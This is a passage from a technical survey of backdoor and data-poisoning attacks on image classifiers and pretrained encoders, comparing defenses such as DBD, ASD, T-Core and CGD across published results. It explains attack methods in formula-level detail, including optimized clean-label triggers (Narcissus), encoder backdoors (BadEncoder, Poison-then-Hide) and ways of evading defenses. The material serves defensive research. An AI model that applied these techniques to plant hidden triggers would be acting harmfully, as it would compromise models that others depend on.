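Shejwalkar et al. and Connor and Emanuele both gave the model a small set of labels that the attacker could not alter. A defender with a poisoned dataset has many more labels to choose from, but any of them may have been altered. Neither paper tested its attack against DBD or ASD, so the reported success rates do not directly apply to those defenses.

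Shejwalkar and colleagues found that ABL had no effect on their attack. On FixMatch, the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time with ABL and 88.1% without it. ABL looks for samples whose loss falls quickly, but the loss on unlabeled images was almost the same for poisoned and clean ones. This result does not carry over to DBD and ASD either, because they can still rank every sample by the label it came with.

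More correct labels may not prevent the attack. Connor and Emanuele's moderate attack also succeeded with 4,000 and 40,000 labels, although they ran each setting only once. DBD's clean pool on CIFAR-10 falls between the two, with 25,000 labels. Training on only the labeled images for the first 20,000 steps lowered attack success only slightly, so a model can be clean when it starts assigning pseudo-labels and still acquire a backdoor from triggered images of the target class.

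This limits what discarding labels can do against a clean-label attack. The model trains on a cat image containing the trigger with the label "cat" if the image enters the clean pool, and with the pseudo-label "cat" if it enters the suspicious pool and the model recognizes it. Splitting the data changes the outcome only if the model fails to recognize the cat or if enough triggered images of other classes offset its effect.

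## Clean-label attacks when labels are discarded

Discarding suspicious labels helps when the attacker's labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack they are right, which weakens every stage of DBD.

Pretraining without labels does not separate the trigger from the target class, because the trigger appears only in images of that class. In the earlier example with 1,250 stamped cat images, the trigger shared as much information with the true class as with the label.

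Low-loss selection is meant to filter out images with wrong labels, but a stamped cat labeled "cat" is labeled correctly. If the trigger has no effect on the loss, a defender who keeps half of the data will keep about 625 of those 1,250 stamped cats. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 altered images to exceed 50% attack success for half of the CIFAR-10 classes. To leave fewer than 75, the defender would have to remove more than 94% of the stamped cats.

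The other stamped cats go into the suspicious pool and lose their labels, but a model that recognizes them will predict "cat" again. Xu and colleagues argue that self-supervised and semi-supervised defenses in general have the same weakness, because relying less on labels does not block a backdoor planted with correctly labeled examples.

### How the label-consistent attack and SIG differ

Before stamping an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the label-consistent attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ on which a separately trained classifier has the highest loss:

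$$x' = \arg\max_{z:\,\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(z, y)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Zhao and Wressnegger allowed changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels and took 30 steps of 2 levels each. Turner and colleagues also proposed using a generative network to blend the image with one from another class, but *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that altering the pixels directly works much better.

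Lowering the model's probability for "cat" from 95% to 20% makes the trigger's weight for "cat" grow 16 times as much in one step, according to the update formula given earlier. The trigger is also the easiest thing for the model to learn, because it stays the same while the alterations differ from image to image.

The alteration helps the attacker only while the label stays "cat". Once the defender discards the label, the alteration can backfire, because the model may assign the cat a pseudo-label from another class.

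SIG leaves the cat easy to recognize. Barni and colleagues add a wave to the brightness of every pixel:

$$x'(i,j) = x(i,j) + \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

where $i$ is the row, $j$ the column, $m$ the width of the image, $f$ the number of waves across it and $\Delta$ their strength. In a 32-pixel image with $f = 6$, the stripes repeat about every five pixels, so a crop half as wide still shows three of them. Flipping the image leaves vertical stripes too. The attack depends on a pattern that is hard to crop out and on a large number of striped images.

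A cat image with SIG's striped trigger should get a low loss and the correct pseudo-label. In theory, this should make SIG more dangerous to a defense that discards labels than the label-consistent attack is.

### Four studies with opposite results

Huang and colleagues tested DBD against the label-consistent attack and reported that the attack almost never succeeded. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Training with More Confidence*, where they compared DBD with their own defense, NONE, which resets neurons that appear to carry a backdoor. But two later studies found that the attack succeeded against DBD nearly every time.

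The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 or a close variant. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels and the second for up to 32. CTRL is the whole-image frequency pattern designed to attack self-supervised pretraining. Each class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so altering 50% of the target class alters 5% of the whole set.

| Study | Attack | Share of target class altered | Target class | No defense | DBD | ASD |
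|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Label-consistent | 6% | Cat | 92.2% / 97.7% | 0.46% / 0.15% | not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | Label-consistent | 25% | Cat | 99.3% / 99.2% | 0.01% / 0.34% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Label-consistent | not stated | not stated | 83.4% | 1.87% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | SIG | not stated | not stated | 99.1% | 1.51% | not tested |
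| Xu and colleagues | Label-consistent | 50% | Airplane | 98.4% | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | SIG | 50% | Airplane | 93.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | CTRL | 50% | Airplane | 95.9% | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Label-consistent | 50% | Airplane | 100% | 100% | not tested |

These differences are far too large to be noise. In the studies where DBD failed, it often gave almost no protection at all.

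### How DBD stopped the label-consistent attack

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues give the same explanation for this result as for their feature plots. They say the alterations make each cat resemble some other class to a network, so the poisoned cats scatter during self-supervised pretraining instead of forming one cluster.

Two results support this. First, only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images (about 1%) were in DBD's clean pool. Second, the attack success rate was lower than a model without a backdoor would normally produce. If a model has 89.67% clean accuracy and its errors are spread evenly over the classes, it should classify about 1.1% of images from other classes as cats. With the weaker alteration, the model classified 0.01% of triggered images as cats. It had apparently learned that the trigger means "not a cat", as it would if it had given many poisoned cats the pseudo-label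 of another class.

With that alteration, the defense also lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.1 points for the dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

Another result in the same paper fits the explanation less well. Huang and colleagues ranked the 5,000 images labeled "cat" by their loss after DBD's second stage. A quarter of the images were poisoned, so a random selection would be about 25% poisoned. Among the 2,250 images with the highest loss, 32.5% were poisoned. If the encoder had represented the altered cats like dogs and frogs, they should have been concentrated at the top of the list, as WaNet's falsely labeled images were. In that test, 97.5% of the top 2,250 images were poisoned.

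DBD barely separated poisoned cats from clean ones, yet almost no poisoned cats entered the clean pool. This could happen if DBD rejected most of the cats, poisoned or not. The 2,250 highest-loss images included about 732 of the 1,250 poisoned ones, and all but 13 of the other 518 also ended up in the suspicious pool. If about 29% of the remaining suspicious images were poisoned, as in the last part of the ranking that the paper covers, the suspicious pool would contain around 4,000 of the 5,000 cats. The clean pool would then hold only about 1,000 cats instead of the 2,500 that an even split would give.

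This inference from two tables assumes that both used the same ranking. But it is plausible, because DBD ranks all classes together and cats are among the hardest CIFAR-10 images to classify. If it is right, DBD was protected largely by the choice of target class.

### Why the results disagree

The target class could explain much of the conflict. Xu et al. and Zhao and Wressnegger both targeted class 0, airplane, which networks usually recognize more easily than cats. More airplane images would enter the clean pool, including more poisoned ones. Running the same attack against DBD with each class as the target would test this. Zhao and Wressnegger did vary the target class, but only in tests of their own defense, Harvey.

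The experiments also differ in the share of images poisoned. DBD succeeded when the attacker altered 6% or 25% of the target class and failed at 50%. Even if the split is equally accurate, a larger share leaves more poisoned images in the clean pool and gives the encoder more images from which to learn the trigger.

However, DBD can stop the attack even when half of the target class is poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger also altered half of the target class in GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset. The label-consistent attack then succeeded 0.00% of the time against DBD with a ResNet-18 and 2.41% of the time with a smaller network. With the ResNet-18, DBD put every poisoned image in the suspicious pool.

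Differences in the trigger are a weaker explanation. Huang and colleagues used a 2×2 square, which random cropping often removes, and a larger or repeated patch might survive better. But that doesn't explain why SIG, whose stripes cover the whole image in any version, succeeded 1.51% of the time in one study and 97.5% in the other. The studies may have differed in the strength of the stripes or the number of striped images.

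Implementation probably matters too, because the disagreement extends to attacks with false labels. Against Blend, a dirty-label attack that DBD is supposed to stop, the four studies divide in the same way:

| Study | Blend against DBD | Label-consistent against DBD |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.73% | 0.01% to 0.46% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.96% | 1.87% |
| Xu and colleagues | 100.0% | 98.3% |
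| Zhao and Wressnegger | 99.9% | 100% |

The two later studies may have run a version of DBD that was already failing for another reason. Xu and colleagues used the BackdoorBench code where it was available. Zhao and Wressnegger say DBD's pretraining lasts 1,000 epochs, while Huang and colleagues used 100 in the defense itself. Training for ten times as long could help the encoder learn the trigger better. The airplane target may also have made Blend harder to stop, so the Blend results do not rule out the target class as the cause.

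The most direct evidence on selection comes from Zhao and Wressnegger, who report that DBD caught 50.46% of the label-consistent poison on CIFAR-10. A random split into halves would catch about as much, which matches the theory that low-loss selection cannot detect poison with correct labels. But the figures have two problems. They are identical to two decimal places for two different networks, while the figures for every other attack differ between the networks. They also imply about 5,000 poisoned images, which is the whole target class instead of the stated half.

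The larger number cannot be right for all of the tests. Harvey detected 99.92% of this poison with the ResNet-18 and removed it before training the final model. If every airplane had been poisoned, hardly any would have remained, and clean accuracy could not have been much above 90%, but it was 93.52%. The row may contain a copying error, so the 50.46% is weak evidence. The 100% attack success rate is a separate measurement that does not depend on the 50.46%.

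On Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack did alter the whole target class, DBD detected 1% of the 500 poisoned images and the attack again succeeded every time. DBD also detected almost none of the dirty-label poison on that dataset, so this failure is weak evidence about the effect of correct labels.

### Why ASD and D-ST fare differently

ASD resisted the label-consistent attack fairly well. Gao and colleagues measured a 0.9% attack success rate with 25% of the target class altered, and Xu and colleagues measured 9.8% with 50% altered. The SIG and CTRL attacks defeated ASD almost completely.

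The way ASD fills its clean pool can explain the difference. During the first 60 epochs, it repeatedly adds the lowest-loss images with each label. An altered airplane from the label-consistent attack is hard to recognize, so it has a high loss and stays out. Stripes don't make an airplane hard to recognize in this way. If half of the airplanes have stripes and ASD chooses airplanes at random, about 55 of the 110 it adds to its ten seeds will be striped. Once the model starts to use the stripes, striped images will have a lower loss than clean ones, and ASD will choose even more of them.

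The later meta-split rejects images whose loss falls sharply after one epoch of training on all the labels. This is well suited to detecting the label-consistent attack, because a model can quickly learn to classify the attack's hard images by their trigger. It does not help detect striped airplanes that the model already classifies correctly, because their loss is near zero and can hardly fall.

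Li and colleagues designed CTRL for self-supervised training, but it was less successful than SIG against DBD, with a success rate of 57.8%. Blurring may be the reason, since DBD's pretraining includes it and it greatly weakened CTRL in the pretraining tests described earlier.

D-ST selects images by how far their features move when the image is rotated, in a model that has already learned the backdoor, so it does not need a false label to detect poisoning. Chen and colleagues originally measured success rates of 0.00% for SIG and 6.40% for the label-consistent attack. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 0.26% for the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and at most 2.15% on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, the dirty-label attacks Blend and WaNet succeeded 55.5% and 99.7% of the time. D-ST's weaknesses therefore depend much more on the trigger than on whether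 the labels are correct.

None of these comparisons tested D-ST against CTRL, but they did test D-BR, a related defense from the group that developed D-ST. D-BR is the repair method described earlier, which alternates unlearning with training on trusted samples. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the label-consistent attack succeeded against D-BR 1.7% of the time, SIG 49.6% and CTRL 98.3%. These results raise concerns about how D-ST selects samples, but they don't measure D-ST itself.

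Defenses that let a model learn the backdoor have an advantage against clean-label attacks. Xu and colleagues tracked the loss of poisoned images during ordinary training and found that it dropped quickly and stayed low for all three clean-label attacks, because the trigger made the model unusually confident in the correct label. ABL, which looks for samples with this loss pattern, reduced attack success to 5.2% for the label-consistent attack, 0.4% for SIG and 2.4% for CTRL, but lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Harvey reduced the label-consistent attack's success to 0.49% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Both methods use the connection between the trigger and the label to find the poison, while DBD is designed to keep its model from learning that connection.

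### Narcissus: a trigger that looks like the target class

The label-consistent attack makes images of the target class harder to recognize and adds an arbitrary trigger. In Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues instead look for a trigger that makes images of the target class even easier to recognize.

The attacker needs images of the target class, $D_t$, and some public images of a similar kind, which may belong to other classes entirely. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained a surrogate model on Tiny-ImageNet and then tuned it for five epochs on the target class. With $f$ for the surrogate, $t$ for the target label and $\Delta$ now for the set of allowed triggers, they solve

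$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{x \in D_t} \ell\left(f(x+\delta),\, t\right)$$

The result is one faint pattern $\delta^*$ that works as a general feature of the class. The attacker adds it to a few training images without changing their labels, then adds it at three times the strength to any other image at test time.

Zeng and colleagues altered 25 images in the target class, "bird", which was 0.5% of that class and 0.05% of the whole set. Their attack succeeded 97.36% of the time. With the same number of images, the label-consistent attack succeeded 3.21% of the time and a dirty-label BadNets attack 88.12%. On Tiny-ImageNet, their attack succeeded 85.81% of the time with 50 altered images, while none of the older attacks they tried exceeded 4%.

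An altered bird image should pass through DBD or ASD easily. Its label is correct and its loss is probably lower than before, so either defense's rule would put it in the clean pool. If it ends up among the suspicious images, the model will probably still predict "bird". Only 25 of the 5,000 bird images are altered, so a defender would have to find nearly all of them. Zeng and colleagues found that trying to remove the trigger reduced accuracy first, because the model relied on the trigger much as it relied on the ordinary features of a bird.

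The alterations used in pretraining might still offer some protection. The basic Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine detail, which blurring would weaken. But an attacker can restrict the trigger to broader patterns, as Zeng and colleagues did to evade a detector that relies on fine detail. DBD's last stage uses MixMatch with crops and flips, and the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded against a model trained with both crops and flips.

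None of this has been tested on a defense that discards labels. The defenses that Zeng and colleagues name (Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, I-BAU, ABL and a frequency-based detector) all work in other ways.

Wicked Oddities, another clean-label attack, uses self-supervised features to choose which images to poison. This could matter for DBD, whose encoder also learns without labels. If an attacker chose images of cats that look like dogs to such an encoder, a model trained in the ordinary way would rely on the trigger to classify them, and the attacker would not have to alter the images beyond adding the trigger. DBD would probably give these images a high loss and discard their labels, and the attack would then depend on whether the model still recognized them as cats. An attacker who expects DBD might do better with typical cats, whose labels DBD is more likely to keep. None of the four studies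 in the tables tested DBD or ASD against Wicked Oddities or Narcissus.

### Whether clean-label attacks need too much poison

A defender could accept this weakness if clean-label attacks were impractical. Huang and colleagues note that these attacks usually perform worse than dirty-label attacks and may fail to create a backdoor.

When Zeng and colleagues simply stamped a trigger on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, they had to stamp about 70% of the target class for the attack to work. Datasets with many classes are harder still to attack this way, because each class is a smaller part of the training set. When Xu and colleagues tested undefended models on CIFAR-100, clean-label attacks succeeded 38.3% of the time on average, while every other group of attacks averaged at least 85.3%. On their ImageNet subset, clean-label attacks averaged 48.1% and every other group at least 98.7%.

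The attacks in the first table succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time without a defense. The label-consistent attack needed only 300 images to exceed a 92% success rate on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger altered all 500 images of one class, 0.5% of the dataset, and reached 99.99%. For dirty-label attacks on the same dataset, they altered 10,000 images. A clean-label attack can therefore need a large share of one class but only a small share of the dataset.

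Whether an attacker can easily control a large share of one class depends on where the data comes from. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system trained on photographs that users submit of themselves. Each user is a class, so a dishonest user could alter every image in the target class. The label-consistent attack would still require images of other people to train the surrogate classifier, but Narcissus can use public photographs of strangers. On a dataset of 83 public figures, altering three photographs of one person was enough for a 99.89% attack success rate.

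When a large share of the target class carries the trigger, the model starts to depend on it and becomes worse at recognizing clean images of that class, which a defender can check. Zeng and colleagues saw this drop with the older clean-label attacks, but not in their main CIFAR-10 test of Narcissus, where accuracy on clean images of birds was 94.1%, slightly higher than the 93.6% of a model trained on clean data.

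## Frozen pretrained encoders and linear probes

A defender could skip DBD's first stage by downloading a pretrained encoder. Candidates include DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The defender then freezes the encoder and trains only a head on the untrusted dataset. If the head is a single linear layer, it is called a linear probe.

Using a frozen, downloaded encoder requires no further pretraining, and the encoder was trained on neither the attacker's labels nor images. False labels can affect only the head, a tiny part of the network. But premise 4 still requires that few false labels reach the head or that the trigger barely changes the features, and a downloaded encoder doesn't guarantee either condition.

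### A backdoor in the head alone

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this setup by freezing a ResNet-18 pretrained with SimCLR on clean, unlabeled STL-10 photographs and training a three-layer head on poisoned CIFAR-10. Poisoned images made up 20% of those labeled "bird", which is 1,250 images or 2.5% of the whole set. The BadNets attack succeeded 92.21% of the time and the Blend attack 89.12%, with clean accuracy of about 85%.

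A small head is enough because a backdoor needs very little of it. Let $g(x)$ be the frozen features of image $x$, and let a linear head score class $k$ as $w_k^\top g(x) + b_k$. Adding the trigger changes the features by some vector $\delta(x)$. An image of class $y$ then scores higher for the target label $t$ than for $y$ when

$$(w_t - w_y)^\top \delta(x) > m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the lead that $y$ had over $t$ before the trigger was added. Suppose that lead is 6 and the trigger raises one feature by 0.5. A weight difference of more than 12 on that feature is enough. If clean images hardly vary in that feature, such a large weight costs almost no clean accuracy, so training on the false labels can easily produce it. An encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs responds to edges, colors and textures, including those of a trigger it has never seen.

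### Why DBD's frozen encoder did better

In DBD's ablation, a head on a frozen encoder learned much less of the backdoor. Chen, Wu and Wang ran a similar test while developing D-ST. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 when the head trained on all the labels.

| Study | Pretraining images | Head | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Poisoned CIFAR-10 | One layer | 5% | 5.20% | 12.19% |
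| Chen, Wu and Wang | Poisoned CIFAR-10 | Classifier, depth not stated | 10% | 2.60% | 99.99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clean STL-10 | Three layers | 2.5% | 92.21% | 89.12% |

The poisoning rate cannot explain the high figures in the last row, because it was the lowest of the three. The type of trigger matters, but it cannot explain the whole gap either, because all three studies in the table used BadNets and Blend, although the exact patches may have differed. On GTSRB, with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 95.0% for BadNets, 90.4% for Blend, 74.4% for SIG and only 8.8% for WaNet. SimCLR encoders have trouble distinguishing WaNet's warp from ordinary alterations.

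The depth of the head is a possible cause, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied it. Three layers with nonlinear steps between them can recognize a trigger from a combination of features that no single linear layer could use. Without those steps, three linear layers can compute only what a single one can. Neither group tested how the length of pretraining affects a frozen encoder's resistance.

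Zhang and colleagues changed the pretraining data only when they also changed the downstream dataset, which trains the head, so their tests cannot separate the effects of the two. One test does show that a head can be vulnerable to BadNets even when its encoder is well suited to the images. The encoder had trained on clean images from 100 ImageNet classes, and the head trained on ten of those classes. BadNets succeeded 92.9% of the time and Blend 40.4%.

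The remaining difference is that DBD's encoder was trained on images containing the trigger. Random cropping often leaves a small square trigger in only one of the two views of an image, and SimCLR then trains the encoder to produce the same features with and without the square. An encoder pretrained on other data doesn't get this training. This would explain why BadNets failed in both studies that pretrained on the poisoned images, while Blend, whose trigger survives cropping, succeeded in one of them. If so, using an encoder that wasn't trained on the poisoned data is a disadvantage for the defender.

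A direct test would pretrain the same network on clean and on poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, then train the same head on each.

### Linear probes and larger encoders

A true linear probe is also easy to corrupt through its labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without its dogs and fish, froze everything except the top layer, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish. For more than 99% of test images, an attacker could reverse the prediction by changing at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels. This is not a backdoor, because the attacker chose which labels to change separately for each test image, but it shows that clean features do not make a linear probe robust to label changes.

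Larger encoders have had less relevant testing. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis trained linear probes on CLIP-style encoders, but they poisoned the encoder's training data, not the probe's labels. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the downstream labels and found that a vision transformer was also vulnerable, with BadNets succeeding 87.6% of the time and Blend 82.5%. DINOv2 and many versions of CLIP use this type of network, but the study did not test a linear probe on clean features from either, which is the setup many users would choose. The results for smaller encoders give little reason to assume that such a probe would be safe.

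### Why other defenses weaken

Many detectors look for poisoned images by examining the features of a network trained on them. Using 30 verified clean images per class, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detected more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average on each of three datasets, while flagging fewer than 2% of the clean images. Its network had been trained in full on the poisoned data, so the features had adapted to the trigger.

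Frozen features cannot adapt in this way. In plots by Zhang and colleagues, poisoned and clean images formed separate groups when the whole network trained on the poisoned labels, but overlapped when only the head did. They also tried six detectors on CIFAR-10. The detector that caught the most BadNets images found 71.9% of them, but the attack still succeeded 76.0% of the time after retraining. The same detector caught none of the Blend images. No detector reduced either attack's success below 39%.

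The head also does not reliably learn poisoned samples before clean ones. With BadNets, it learned both at about the same speed, and with Blend, it learned the clean samples faster. This defeats ABL, which isolates and unlearns the samples whose loss falls fastest. On GTSRB under BadNets, ABL isolated 1,960 images, none of them poisoned, whereas a random selection of that size would have included about 28 poisoned images. Unlearning the isolated images lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 38.3% and left attack success at 61.8%.

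The BadNets result shows that a defender using a frozen encoder cannot rely on low loss to identify clean data. DBD assumes that low loss does identify it, which should hold if the head learns clean samples faster.

### T-Core

Zhang and colleagues propose a defense, T-Core, that starts from a few images it can trust and avoids relying on loss until later. It has four steps:

1. **Choose seeds.** Train a head on all the given labels. In each class, cluster the images by their features at three successive layers and keep those in the largest cluster every time. From these, select the 1% of the class whose nearest neighbors change least between layers.
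2. **Expand the seeds.** Train the head on the dataset while also training it on the seeds with random wrong labels. This stops the head from fitting clean images, so the samples with the *highest* loss are probably clean. Add them and repeat until the trusted subset holds 10% of the dataset.
3. **Filter the encoder.** Damage the network's accuracy by adjusting its normalization layers, then learn which channels, or feature detectors, help most to restore accuracy on the trusted subset. Reset the 10% that help least.
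4. **Train the final model.** Train the head and the reset channels on the trusted subset, then enlarge it with low-loss samples and finally with ASD's meta-split, until it holds 90% of the dataset.

T-Core retrains about a tenth of the encoder's channels instead of freezing the whole encoder. This can remove an encoder backdoor and also lets the encoder adapt to the new dataset.

The seeds contained no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests. On CIFAR-10, the expanded 5,000-image subset contained at most two poisoned images under any of seven attacks. T-Core reduced the success rate of Blend from 89.1% to 5.9% and of SIG from 89.1% to 2.5%, while clean accuracy rose by more than two points. On the ten ImageNet classes, every attack succeeded less than 4% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 6.1 points. The whole process took about 18 minutes on CIFAR-10.

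The stopping point is important. When the clean pool held 90% of CIFAR-10, it contained 13 images poisoned by the Blend attack. At 95%, it contained 88, and the attack succeeded 79.4% of the time. The 90% setting also cannot be safe at every poisoning rate, because a pool of that size must contain poisoned images if more than 10% of the dataset is poisoned.

An attacker who knows the encoder, the dataset and the defense can also target the seeds. Zhang and colleagues designed a trigger that moves an image's features toward those of the target class at several layers. When they limited the changes to 4, 8, 12 and 16 brightness levels per pixel, attack success was 5.7%, 13.4%, 21.5% and 92.5%. At the 16-level limit, 38 poisoned images were among the seeds.

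### When the encoder carries the backdoor

A downloaded encoder may already contain a backdoor, in which case correct downstream labels give no protection. In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong altered a trained encoder so that images with a trigger received features like those of a target class. They applied the method to CLIP's image encoder, and classifiers built on it inherited the backdoor. This included CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which compares an image with written class names and needs no training on labeled images.

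Zhang and colleagues tested BadEncoder and DRUPE, a later attack designed to keep triggered images' features within the normal range. With altered STL-10 encoders and clean CIFAR-10 labels, BadEncoder succeeded 98.9% of the time and DRUPE 80.5%. T-Core lowered these rates to 5.2% and 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from about 71% to 61% for BadEncoder and 64% for DRUPE.

Both attacks require someone to tamper with the encoder before releasing it. An attacker who can only poison the pretraining images often gets a weaker backdoor. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* reports that the patch attack of Saha and colleagues succeeded between about 13% and 39% of the time when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. But poisoning a very small share of the data can be enough to affect an encoder trained on images and captions. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01%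 of the training data for a CLIP-style encoder, which then gave pairs of triggered images features with an average similarity of 0.78.

Another way to detect a backdoored encoder is to compare it with others. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) build on the observation that separately trained large encoders tend to represent the same images as similar. They train a small network to predict whether a suspect encoder's features for an image match those of trusted encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP. A mismatch suggests a trigger, and a second version of the network can correct the features. The defender needs at least one trusted encoder, and may prefer to build the classifier on it instead. The method also cannot detect a backdoor that is only in the head.

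Fine-tuning the whole encoder, as DBD does in its last stage, does not reliably remove a backdoor. It cut one older attack's success rate from 99% to 0%, but Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed a backdoor to survive it. They optimize a trigger on simulated fine-tuned models, plant the backdoor, and then train the encoder to suppress it before release. Fine-tuning on clean data reactivates the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%.

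The attacker has to anticipate the victim's task and collect similar data. In one test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with one set of aerial photographs, and the victim fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on another. The fine-tuned model assigned 94.1% of triggered images to the target class. Six of the seven defenses tested either did not reliably remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy or failed after further fine-tuning. The seventh could detect and repair the backdoor, but only in CLIP models.

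### A frozen model as a check on labels

A pretrained model is more useful when no part of it trains on the suspect labels. Xu and colleagues' CLIP-guided defense (CGD) uses CLIP's zero-shot predictions to check a dataset's labels. CLIP may detect a trigger, but it hasn't been trained to associate that trigger with "cat", so it should still assign a low probability to the label "cat" for a frog image stamped with the trigger.

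CGD gives each image $x$ with label $y$ two scores:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}} = -\ln p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad s_{\text{model}} = -\ln p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

The second score comes from a model trained normally for five epochs on the poisoned dataset. A high CLIP score suggests a false label, while an unusually low model score suggests a clean-label attack, whose trigger lowers the loss. CGD thus combines versions of DBD's and ABL's rules.

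By default, CGD treats an image as poisoned if it is in the top 10% by CLIP score or the bottom 10% by model score. It treats an image as clean if it is outside both the top 20% by CLIP score and the bottom 20% by model score. On CIFAR-10, the group treated as poisoned therefore has at least 5,000 images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, only 2,500 images are actually poisoned, so at least half of that group is clean.

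The defense then fine-tunes the backdoored model with three losses. The first trains it on the clean group, the second raises its loss on the poisoned group's labels, and the third moves its predictions for the poisoned group toward CLIP's. The third loss gives mistakenly flagged images a reasonable replacement label. Adding it to the other two also cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to 0.1%.

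In the main tests of CGD on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured an average attack success of 0.2% over 11 attacks, with clean accuracy of 93.2%. Average attack success was 0.6% on CIFAR-100, 1.0% on GTSRB and 0.1% on an ImageNet subset. CGD also stopped the attacks that are hardest for defenses that discard labels, with success rates on CIFAR-10 of 0.0% for SIG and GCB and 0.1% for CTRL. Once the backdoored model exists, the defense takes less than three minutes.

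The defense can work even when CLIP is inaccurate. When Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 7.5%, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. That accuracy is still 15 times better than chance, since random guessing among 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. An attack called BPP, whose trigger slightly reduces the number of colors in an image, succeeded 100% of the time despite CGD. Blend succeeded only 0.1% of the time, because CGD could still identify Blend's images using the model score.

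CGD also worked when CLIP itself was backdoored. Xu and colleagues tested a CLIP whose trigger differed from the dataset's, one with the same trigger but a different target, and one with the same trigger and target. Neither the dataset's trigger nor CLIP's succeeded more than 0.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the model score, which easily detects a simple BadNets patch. A subtler shared trigger might be harder to detect.

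A defender can also counter clean-label attacks by comparing images with known examples of the poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) train an encoder on the labeled CIFAR-100 dataset, freeze it, and use it to measure how similar each suspect image is to a few images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. They tested it against Narcissus and Wicked Oddities. Among the defenses they compared, only SAGE suppressed these attacks without discarding too much data. One other defense allowed fewer successful attacks, but its clean accuracy fell below 50%. SAGE's main drawback is that someone must first find and verify some of the poison.

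### Certified limits on label flipping

Some defenses come with a proof that a given number of false labels cannot change a prediction. The two main ones for deep features fit a simple head on an encoder trained without the labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use randomized smoothing. Imagine flipping every training label with probability $q$, training a classifier, and repeating this for all possible sets of flips. The final prediction is the class that wins most often, weighted by the probability of each set. If the winner's share is $p$, then in a two-class problem, the prediction stays the same for any attack that changes at most

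$$r = \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

labels. With $q = 0.12$, a guarantee against ten changed labels requires $p$ to be within about $2\times10^{-14}$ of 1. No one could estimate such a probability by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a least-squares linear head, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and calculate a bound on $p$ directly. They extend the method to more classes. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR features, half of the test images were classified correctly with a guarantee against 175 changed labels.

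Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a larger guarantee by voting. SS-DPA, the semi-supervised version of their method, trains SimCLR once on all the images. It then sorts the images by pixel values, assigns them in turn to $k$ groups, and trains one linear classifier on each group's labels. The classifiers vote on each test image.

A changed label affects only one group and so at most one vote. That vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, its prediction is safe against

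$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed labels. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 when the rival class has a lower number, because such a class wins ties. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a frog image, with 620 votes for frog (class 6), 180 for cat (class 3) and fewer for every other class. The guarantee is $\lfloor(620-181)/2\rfloor = 219$ labels. After 219 successful changes, frog still leads by 401 to 399. One more makes it 400 to 400, and cat wins the tie.

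The number of classifiers sets a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the guarantee. These are the results of Levine and Feizi on CIFAR-10:

| Classifiers | Labels for each | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changed labels tolerated by half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
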